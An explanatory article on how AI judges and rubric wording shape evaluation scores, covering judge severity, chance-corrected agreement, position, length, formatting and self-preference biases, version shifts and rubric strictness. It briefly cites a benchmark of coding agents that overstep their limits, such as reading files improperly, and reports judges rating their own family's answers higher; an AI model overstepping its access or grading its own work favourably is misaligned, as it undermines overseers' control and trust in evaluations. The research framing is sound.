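# One judge or several: how the choice of AI judge and the strictness of its rubric change evaluation scores

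## How a judge and a rubric produce a score

Open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay or summarising a piece of code, have no answer key for grading a language model's answers. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a single test may involve tens of thousands of answers, so researchers often use a second language model, called the judge. The judge follows a rubric, which is a set of written instructions on what to look for and how to turn the findings into a score. Many rubrics consist of criteria, each a single requirement that the judge can assess separately. The result may be a mark out of ten, a win rate against another model, or a reported rate, which is the share of outputs that the judge passes or labels as showing some behaviour.

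Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare six chatbots' answers to the 80 questions of a new test set, MT-Bench, and checked its choices against about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 matched a human vote 85% of the time and two humans matched each other 81% of the time. With ties included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%.

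### From one answer to a reported rate

An invented example shows how a score is produced. Someone tells a chatbot that their train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, and that the office is a 15-minute walk from the station. They ask whether they can make a 16:00 meeting. The chatbot replies that the train arrives at 15:45 and the walk ends at exactly 16:00. It says they can make the meeting because trains on that line are never late.

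The choice of question already affects the score, because a test set full of sums this easy will produce higher marks than a hard one. The score also depends on which of many possible replies the model happened to give.

The evaluator then decides what else the judge sees. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade maths answers, it accepted a wrong one in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, and showing it a solution it had worked out separately cut them to 3.

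*L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, uses a rubric in a typical way. The judge receives the task, the answer, an expert's reference answer and one criterion, and returns pass or fail. The score is the total weight of the passed criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights, with negative weights acting as penalties. Suppose the train rubric gives 3 points for the right arrival time, 2 for a clear yes or no and 1 for a warning that there is no slack, and deducts 1 for an unsupported claim. The reply earns 5 points, misses the warning and loses 1 point for the remark about punctuality, so it scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. Without the penalty it would score 0.83. A stricter wording of "clear" could also change the score, as could a more severe judge, meaning one that consistently tends to mark lower under the same rubric.

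The numbers on the rating scale also affect scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four different scales, then converted all ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Most setups came close to the human average, with a mean difference of 0.11 points. But changing the scale alone could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. This was mostly due to a toxicity scale from −3 to 3, probably because a zero in the middle suggests "neutral" rather than "halfway toxic".

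To report a pass rate, the evaluator needs a threshold that turns each mark into a pass or a fail. The train reply passes at 0.6 and fails at 0.7. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning under German law, points out that a judge's marks can correlate strongly with human graders' marks and still differ from them by a large constant amount, so the judge and the graders may disagree about who passes.

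Finally, the evaluator has to combine the verdicts into a score. If one answer meets 9 of its 10 criteria and another meets 1 of 2, pooling all the criteria gives 10 out of 12, or 83%. Averaging the two answers' scores gives 70%. The share of answers that meet every criterion is zero. All three are reasonable summaries of the same verdicts, and a reader who sees only "83%" cannot tell which one the evaluator chose.

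### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In the train example, the judge scores a single answer. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to miss fine differences and to fluctuate more when the judge model changes. They also noted that pairwise comparison scales poorly, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

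*PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell good from bad use of a user's personal history, found that judges often miss fine differences when they score replies one at a time. Five judges saw 403 pairs of replies, one sound and one flawed. When they scored each reply alone from 1 to 5, they gave the sound one a higher score in 63.0% of pairs, the same score in 35.9%, and a lower score in about 1%. When they saw both replies together, they picked the sound one 89.0% of the time. Comparing the replies directly therefore separated them more often, but it also raised the share of wrong judgments from about 1% to about 11%.

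A judge that has to choose between two answers can name a winner even when they hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers on a 10-point scale. The average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The same models still named winners when they had to choose, and on many questions where the answers were nearly level, the winner changed from run to run.

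The order of the two answers also affects the result. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer comes first. That is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons Anand collected. Running each pair in both orders removes most of this effect but doubles the number of judgments. It doesn't correct for irrelevant features of the answers themselves, which sway comparisons more easily than they sway single scores, according to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025).

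The comparison format is probably still better for ranking similar systems, but it is little use for counting how often a behaviour occurs. A judge can identify which of two answers shows more of the behaviour without establishing how many answers show it at all.

### One overall mark or separate criteria

An evaluator can also ask for one mark for the whole answer or for a verdict on each criterion. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, using three judges to score 16 models. With a single mark from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. With yes/no criteria, the figure rose to 14. After the team removed about a third of the criteria, all 16 ranks matched, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from 33.3 to 48.9 points.

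The jump from 7 to 14 is the informative result. The filter discarded criteria that every model passed or every model failed, and others on which the worst model beat the two best, so the spread was bound to widen. The team also chose which criteria to discard using the same judges and models that it then used to measure the improvement. It did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so the result concerns only agreement among the judges.

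*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that LLM scores matched human graders' scores most closely on a set of essays with one overall mark, and that LLMs had more difficulty on a set that required six marks at once. The essays also differed between these sets, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the rubric format.

A judge can score each criterion in a separate request or the whole list in one request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used separate requests as its main method to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the verdict on the others. Sending the whole list at once is cheaper, and *Prosa* did this. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that batching criteria is more efficient but less accurate.

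### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel judgements agree. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable even though its readings are wrong.

Random error makes a judge less reliable. The judge may pass a borderline answer on one run and fail it on the next, but these errors largely cancel out over a large test. With 100 answers and a pass rate near 50%, chance alone leaves a margin of about 10 percentage points either way; with 10,000 answers, the margin is about 1 point. A larger test does not reduce steady bias. A judge that rejects every correct answer written in note form wrongly rejects the same share of answers at either size, and the larger test only narrows the margin around the wrong score.

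Anand worked out what this means for comparisons between systems. Suppose one judge scores all the answers. As the number of questions grows without limit, the share of score variation that reflects real differences between systems approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{s}}{\sigma^2_{s}+\sigma^2_{sj}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{s}$ is the variance between the systems and $\sigma^2_{sj}$ is the variance that arises because particular judges favour particular systems. The number of questions does not appear. For MT-Bench questions under a general 0-to-5 rubric, with current models as judges, the limit was 0.798. In a smaller experiment with pairwise comparisons it was 0.986, so the format of the question removed most of this error.

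Reliability is also easy to mismeasure. When Anand first tried repeat runs, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of the earlier response, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent to anyone who didn't notice.

### Sensitivity and specificity

For yes/no verdicts, two numbers describe a judge's mistakes against an expert reference, the labels of qualified people. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the judge labels correctly, and specificity is the share of true negatives. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, showed how the two distort a reported rate. If $\theta$ is the true rate, then on average

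$$\text{reported rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

In their example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. At a true rate of 75%, the two kinds of mistake balance and the reported rate is right. At a true rate of 90% the judge reports 84%, and at 20% it reports 42%. Two models whose true rates differ by 70 points would therefore appear to differ by only 42 points.

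The problem is worst for rare behaviours. If only 2% of answers show a behaviour, this judge will report it in about 31% of them, and nearly all of those reports will be false alarms. Raising the sensitivity to 1.0 would hardly help, because almost all the answers are negatives, and the specificity determines how many of those the judge wrongly flags.

### Agreement beyond chance

Many papers summarise a judge with one figure, the percentage of items on which it matches a human. Two raters who guess will also match on some items, and chance-corrected measures allow for that. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

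$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters actually match, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by luck alone, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a judge and an expert agree on 85% of answers, and each says yes half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. Now suppose they again agree on 85%, but each says yes 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. Kappa is lower in the second case because the two raters seldom reject the same answers. Out of 200 answers, each rejects 20, but only 5 of those are the same, so they disagree on 30 of the 35 answers that at least one of them rejects.

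Researchers differ on how to handle kappa when some labels are rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents that overstep their limits, one judge reached a kappa of 0.85 for improper file reading and slightly below zero for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its lopsided label sets and reports raw agreement with two alternative coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Omitting kappa is defensible when there are too few positives to estimate anything. However, a low kappa can result from either a quirk of the formula or a judge that misses most of the rare cases, and reporting sensitivity and specificity together shows which.

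Basic kappa also treats all disagreements alike. On an ordered scale, a near miss is less serious than an opposite verdict, so *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) adds a weighted version. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It can also count large gaps more heavily than small ones, and it works with any number of raters. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

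The choice of human comparison matters as much as the choice of coefficient. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three software studies that had compared each judge with the pooled rating of several people, usually the median. Pooling smooths out individual differences, so matching the pooled rating is easier for a judge than matching another person's rating is for a human. When the team compared each human with the pooled ratings of the rest, the best judge from each of the three studies fell below the human level overall.

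### Raw agreement across 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how much raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad. They ran 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of answer pairs, producing about 541,000 judgements.

| Test set | What the labels record | Raw agreement minus kappa (mean, points) | Range of kappa |
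|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human preference, ties allowed | 38.6 | 0.376–0.511 |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | 23.7 | 0.271–0.875 |
| RewardBench | Chosen against rejected answer | 10.2 | 0.616–0.898 |

Most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench seems to come from ties. The raw agreement of 0.85 leaves out the items that humans called ties, while kappa appears to cover all three labels. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement among three balanced labels, but an agreement of 0.85 with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of about 0.78, and they report values near 0.48.

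RewardBench is a simpler case because it has two labels and the team randomised the order of the answers. Chance agreement is therefore close to one half, and kappa should be about twice the raw agreement minus one. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 93.7% of the labels, so the expected kappa was 0.874; the measured kappa was 0.873. Under these conditions, the gap between raw agreement and kappa roughly equals the judge's error rate, so correcting for chance lowers weak judges' scores the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.956 to 0.898, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.831 to 0.622.

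A judge that does well on one test set can do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where it agreed with 66.4% of the labels and had a kappa of 0.283. A judge can also be consistent and still favor one position. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time the team reran it on MT-Bench, and its alpha of 0.992 was the highest among the rerun judges. Yet it chose the answer in the same position in about 69% of its comparisons, even though each answer had appeared in both positions.

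## What one judge contributes to the score

Human examiners differ in how harshly they mark, and researchers who study them have long split a mark into parts. The same split works for a language model that acts as a judge:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality of the output} + \text{judge's severity} + \text{judge's reaction to this output} + \text{random variation}$$

Suppose an essay deserves 600 points out of 1,000. The judge marks all essays about 100 points too low. It also takes off another 40 points for this essay's chatty tone, and on this run it happens to give 15 more than usual. The essay gets 475.

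An evaluator who sees only the score of 475 cannot recover any of its parts. Repeated runs of the judge on the same essay would average near 460, which isolates the random variation but leaves the other three parts mixed together. Scoring more essays doesn't separate them either, because an average of 500 over 1,000 essays could mean that the essays are mediocre or that the judge is severe.

When a second judge scores the same essays, the gap between the two judges' average scores is their difference in severity. Once repeat runs have averaged out the noise, any disagreement on individual essays beyond that gap comes from the judges' different reactions to them. Detecting an error that all the judges share requires an outside reference, such as expert scores, no matter how many judges are used.

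How much each part matters depends on the use of the score. Severity shifts all systems' scores by roughly the same amount, so it mostly cancels out when one judge compares two systems, but not when an evaluator compares a score with a fixed pass mark or another judge's score. Reactions to particular outputs can distort even a comparison under one judge, if that judge happens to favour the way one system writes. Such reactions kept Anand's limit for MT-Bench below 1.

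### Twelve judges on the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured these parts with 12 judges from four providers and 2,377 student essays. The main set was 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English school essays from a 2012 competition, each scored by two trained raters. Every judge scored every essay at least three times, except that one judge became unavailable before the English essays. The study took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

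Sunkavalli pre-registered the study by writing down the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. This makes it harder to report only the tests that worked. The evidence for the record's date comes from Sunkavalli's own files, but Sunkavalli also reports several predictions that failed.

On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. The 219-point difference, on a 1,000-point scale, is more than one 40-point step per competency. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human marks at between .47 and .56. A constant gap between a judge's scores and the human marks doesn't affect the correlation, so the 12 judges would seem nearly interchangeable to someone choosing by correlation alone.

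The human marks on these essays come from practice websites that don't identify their graders, so each judge's absolute severity is uncertain. The spread between judges doesn't depend on those marks. The English essays, marked by two trained raters, allow a firmer comparison. The raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it, depending on the essay set. A range over 11 judges will naturally exceed a gap between two people, but measured by standard deviation, the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times the humans'. All 11 judges also marked every set lower than the humans did, so averaging their scores would have left a large error.

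When there is a pass mark, a judge's severity can greatly affect which essays pass. Sunkavalli set the pass mark at 4 out of 6 on one of the English sets and took one trained rater's marks as correct. Essays that this rater passed but the median judge failed made up 66% of the whole set. Essays that this rater passed but the other trained rater failed made up 4%.

Because the judges scored each Brazilian essay repeatedly, Sunkavalli could also estimate how much each part adds to the variation in scores. The standard deviations below are calculated from the published variances.

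| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% | 117 |
| Essay topics | 3.5% | 29 |
| Judge's severity | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge's reaction to particular essays | 14.3% | 59 |
| Judge's reaction to particular topics | 1.0% | 16 |
| Random variation between runs | 7.8% | 43 |

Severity is the largest source of score variation that comes from the judge. Judges also score particular essays higher or lower than their overall severity would predict, which adds almost as much variation, and no fixed correction removes it. These shares depend on the sample. If the essays were very similar, they would account for less of the variation and the judges for more.

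A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because a very high human mark is sometimes a lucky one and any second mark for that essay will tend to be lower. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one trained rater's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern held on two of the four sets, disappeared on another and reversed on the last. Where it holds, adding the same number of points to every score won't correct it, because the judges score weak essays too high and strong ones too low.

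A judge's severity also depends on the rubric. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed much the same (a rank correlation of .89), but rewording the English rubric changed the order considerably (.56).

The study also tested whether separate requests reduce halo effects between criteria. Six inexpensive judges marked each competency in a separate request. The median excess correlation between the marks fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges showed a drop. It remains unclear whether AI judges show more halo than trained humans. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they might, but a second, which used the same essays for judges and humans, found no sign of it.

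One of the failed predictions was that correcting for severity would change which judges look best. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by weighted kappa against the human marks, estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was .029 in kappa and chance alone could produce swaps of up to .107, so chance could explain all of them. This is weak evidence that severity is harmless when choosing a judge, because the test could only have detected reversals larger than about .11, and all the judges' kappas on the full set lay between .18 and .38.

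### Replacing the judge

Providers update their models, so a judge can change between two evaluations even if its name stays almost the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
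| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. They went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet line, so the shift from one update does not predict the shift from the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils' essay scores would fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks, with no change in the writing.

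Agreement with humans clearly changed in four of the five cases, so Sunkavalli's prediction that only severity would change also failed. Severity is easier to monitor than agreement. Scoring the same 20 essays under both versions was usually enough to detect the four larger shifts, and the smallest needed about 100 essays. All the judges ran on a single hosting platform, so a shift could come from the model or from how the platform ran it.

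A newer or larger judge may be no more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. Only two of the 18 comparisons between adjacent sizes or releases showed a reliable gain, and both were between the 1.7 and 4 billion parameter models. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% between those two sizes. No MiniMax release differed reliably from the one before it.

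The benefit of a larger judge also depended on the test. The largest Qwen3 model scored 67.8% on LLMBar. On PandaLM, a broader set of answer pairs, it scored 76.9%, slightly below the smallest model's 77.9%. When two judges from other companies were added to the comparison, a different judge scored highest on each of the three pairwise test sets.

The stable accuracy of the MiniMax releases doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's large shifts. In the 18 comparisons, the judge only had to pick the better of two answers, so the results couldn't reveal how severe it was. Two releases can also be equally accurate and still give different verdicts, since the newer one may correct 20 old errors and make 20 new ones. Similar accuracy is therefore not a good enough reason to mix scores from two versions of a judge.

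### Asking the same judge again

A common response to noisy scores is to run the judge several times and take the average. This reduces random variation and nothing else. Sunkavalli measured repeatability as

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{random}}/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of runs. With the average variances for the Brazilian essays, one run gives 0.88 and three runs give 0.96. Neither severity nor the judge's reactions to particular essays appear in the formula, so repeatability can approach 1 while a judge's scores stay 189 points too low.

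The same variances show that repeat runs with one judge improve accuracy only slightly. If the target is the average score from a large group of such judges, a single score from one randomly chosen judge has a typical error of about 98 points. Averaging three runs from that judge reduces the error to 92, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at 88. The group average may also be wrong, and repeat runs can't correct that.

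Much of the random variation was avoidable. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes a model's output vary from run to run. Lowering the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation, depending on the judge, and changed no judge's average by more than 9 points. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge's three-run averages were further from the human marks than the two trained raters were from each other.

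Repeat votes hardly improve pairwise verdicts either. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 48.2%. Majority voting helps when voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, but this judge was usually wrong and tended to repeat its mistakes. Across the Qwen3 models, errors on repeated runs had a correlation of at least .94. The MiniMax judges were more accurate and had lower correlations, from .66 to .71, but extra votes still added little. Different judges may share fewer errors than repeated runs of the same judge.

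A judge can give nearly the same scores every time and still agree poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only .275 and .340, respectively, although the humans agreed closely with each other (.967 on average). Both judges are old, and the answers came from a very weak model, so the low correlations may not apply to current judges.

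### Position, length, formatting and family

How a judge responds to particular outputs is easiest to study when researchers know what should not affect its judgments. In pairwise comparisons, the order of the answers is one such factor. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest preference for one position. Closely related judges can differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro departed from an even split between the first and second positions by only 0.2 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash departed from it by 12.5.

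*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference probably comes from the test, which showed the judges two identical answers and allowed a tie. This is an easy case, and Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that judges always called identical answers a tie. Position can matter more when two answers differ but neither is clearly better.

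A high rate of reversals is a sign of position bias rather than random indecision. If a judge picks one answer with probability $p$ whatever the order, the chance that it names different winners in the two orders is $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models and found that Gemma 2 reversed its choice in 78.8% of pairs, which is too often for random indecision to explain.

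Judges also differ in how they treat length. Soumik gave them pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the padded version by 44 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter version by 12 points. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

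Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their judges, including the same Llama and Gemini models. The MT-Bench answers they used differ in much more than length. Their result is still surprising, because *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that a predictor using only surface features, such as length and formatting, could match 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. Judges that mostly agree with those votes should show some preference for the same features. Soumik's controlled pairs are probably the better guide to how a judge reacts to padding.

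Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests, which compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured markdown by 76 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 72, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68, Llama 3.3 70B by 40 and GPT-4o by only 10. Markdown might be easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges with the stronger preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide for most of these judges.

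It is harder to tell whether a judge favours answers from its own family of models, because those answers may really be better. In an experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16.0 points more support than it gave other families' answers, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.4 points less. The judges as a whole rated Qwen's answers the strongest of the four families' and Yi's the weakest, so these gaps alone can't show that the Qwen judge is biased or that the Yi judge is fair.

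The solution is to hold the answers fixed and change the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other three judges, counting ties as half. Yi's answers won 49.7% under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the others. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from having a relative as judge. Awuni and colleagues express the support that judge $j$ gives to family $c$ as

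$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is the judge's general tendency, $b_c$ is the strength of the family's answers and $\gamma_{jc}$ is this judge's particular reaction to them. In pairwise comparisons $a_j$ drops out, because each comparison has one win to give. Comparing families under one judge still mixes $b_c$ with $\gamma_{jc}$, whereas comparing judges on the same answers removes $b_c$. A study with one judge can only make the first comparison.

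All four model families scored higher, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, when the judge came from the same family. Familiar wording may be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though such a correlation doesn't establish the cause.

More recent models also favour their own answers, even when they cannot see who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question with the names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names reduced the preference slightly, by 0.09 places.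 The comparison with physicians' own rankings is unfinished, so the preference is measured only against the other models' rankings.

A judge's severity and its preference for its own answers need separate measures. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the eight models, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 5-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It probably scores all answers severely, but its own less severely than those of other models.

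Judges don't always favor models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong sign of this preference among its three judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found none in Llama judges on a set of health questions, but the small Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points. The preference was weaker on instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify. An evaluator can only tell whether a judge has this bias by testing it on the task at hand.

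### Consistent judges that miss real changes

Most tests of bias check whether a verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A judge that gives every answer the same verdict would pass these tests, so *A Judge Should Know What Changed* also tested whether verdicts change when they should.

Seven judges graded whether scientific claims went further than their evidence allowed. The team made small edits to the claims, some of which changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Others changed the meaning, for instance by removing the word "may", or by saying that a method improves results in all river basins when the original claim said it may improve them in one. Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim go further than the evidence. After discarding edits that had not worked as intended, the team had 246 that changed the meaning and 96 that did not.

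The team turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cutoff chosen to leave the verdict unchanged for at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. For the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, verdicts changed for 56.1% of the meaning-altering edits.

All seven judges responded more often to edits that widened a claim than to edits that made it more confident. They responded to 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but to only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, since both kinds of edit changed the length of the text by similar amounts.

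The average of 31.9% probably understates what a strong judge can do. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and some used so few distinct grades that a change they detected might not have altered the verdict. The cutoffs also favoured stability, and looser ones would have caught more real changes but raised more false alarms.

A judge can be consistent without being valid, because it may also keep its verdict when the meaning of a claim changes. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 97.9% of the harmless edits and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 96.8%, so a consistency check would rate Scout slightly higher. But when an edit changed what the claim meant, Scout changed its verdict only 9.3% of the time, compared with 40.8% for Flash-Lite.

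## How stricter or looser wording moves a reported rate

A rubric's strictness is how much an answer must show before the judge may pass it or count it as an instance of a behaviour. It differs from severity, which is a property of the judge. An evaluator can change strictness by editing one sentence of the rubric, and the reported rate will move even though the answers and the judge stay the same.

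A rubric's strictness sets the threshold for what the judge counts. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot admits that it is unsure. In some answers the chatbot says outright that it doesn't know, in others it only uses a stray "probably", and many fall in between. The rubric determines how clear an admission must be to count. With a stricter rubric, the judge counts fewer answers by mistake but misses more real admissions, so specificity rises and sensitivity falls.

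This trade-off holds only when two wordings require more or less of the same thing. Recommending an expert is a different behaviour from admitting doubt. If a rubric meant to measure admitted doubt counts only answers that recommend seeing an expert, it looks strict, but the judge could end up with both more misses and more false alarms. A simple check is whether nearly every answer that the judge counts under the stricter wording also counts under the looser one, as it should.

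### What sets the threshold

The reported rate of a behaviour depends heavily on whether the judge needs an explicit statement as evidence or may infer the behaviour from the rest of the answer. This choice matters most for behaviours that can occur in an answer without being stated, such as a step of reasoning.

A rubric's wording can also determine whether a partial answer gets credit. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had judges grade answers from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a list of criteria for each. Their prompt included a rule that when a criterion used a phrase like "such as", an answer could meet the core requirement without mentioning every example. Without that rule, an answer that names only fever might fail a criterion about "warning signs such as fever, rash and a stiff neck".

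Under the same prompt, a criterion that describes a fault, such as "contains inaccuracies", applied only if the answer had that fault. An answer that never mentions a dose would therefore avoid the penalty for "gives a wrong dose" but would fail "gives the correct dose".

All-or-nothing rules quickly become harder to pass as criteria are added. If an answer has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it has a 60% chance of meeting all of ten and a 36% chance of meeting all of twenty.

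Finally, the evaluator needs a default for doubtful cases. If a judge is unsure about 15% of the answers, counting all of them as positive instead of negative adds 15 percentage points to the reported rate. Defaults can also be built into the software, where readers rarely look. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges compare two answers and told them to choose a tie when in doubt. Their software also recorded "no preference" whenever it could not extract a verdict from the judge's reply. This happened about 0.06% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, but 8% to 40% of the time with DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the setup.

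### One set of answers, two reported rates

The formula from Lee and colleagues shows how changing the threshold changes a reported rate. Suppose that, by expert standards, 30% of model A's answers admit uncertainty. With a loose rubric that counts any hedge, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. With a strict rubric that requires an explicit statement, it has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99.

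Out of 1,000 answers, 300 admit uncertainty and 700 don't. Under the loose rubric, the judge finds 285 of the 300 and wrongly counts 105 of the 700, so it reports 39.0%. Under the strict rubric, it finds 180 and wrongly counts 7, so it reports 18.7%. Model B has a true rate of 20%, and the same error rates give these results:

| | True rate | Reported under the loose rubric | Reported under the strict rubric |
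|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 39.0% | 18.7% |
| Model B | 20% | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| Gap (points) | 10 | 8.0 | 5.9 |

Model A stays ahead under both rubrics, but both shrink its lead, and the strict rubric shrinks it more. The reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.80 for the loose rubric and 0.59 for the strict one.

How common the behaviour is determines which rubric gives the more accurate rate. At a true rate of 2%, the judge reports 16.6% under the loose rubric and 2.2% under the strict one. At a true rate of 80%, it reports 79.0% under the loose rubric and 48.2% under the strict one, because misses then outnumber false alarms.

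Under the strict rubric, 96% of the model A answers that the judge counts really do admit uncertainty, compared with 73% under the loose one. The strict rubric is therefore better for someone who needs a few solid examples, while the loose one is better for someone who wants to catch nearly every case and have people check them afterwards.

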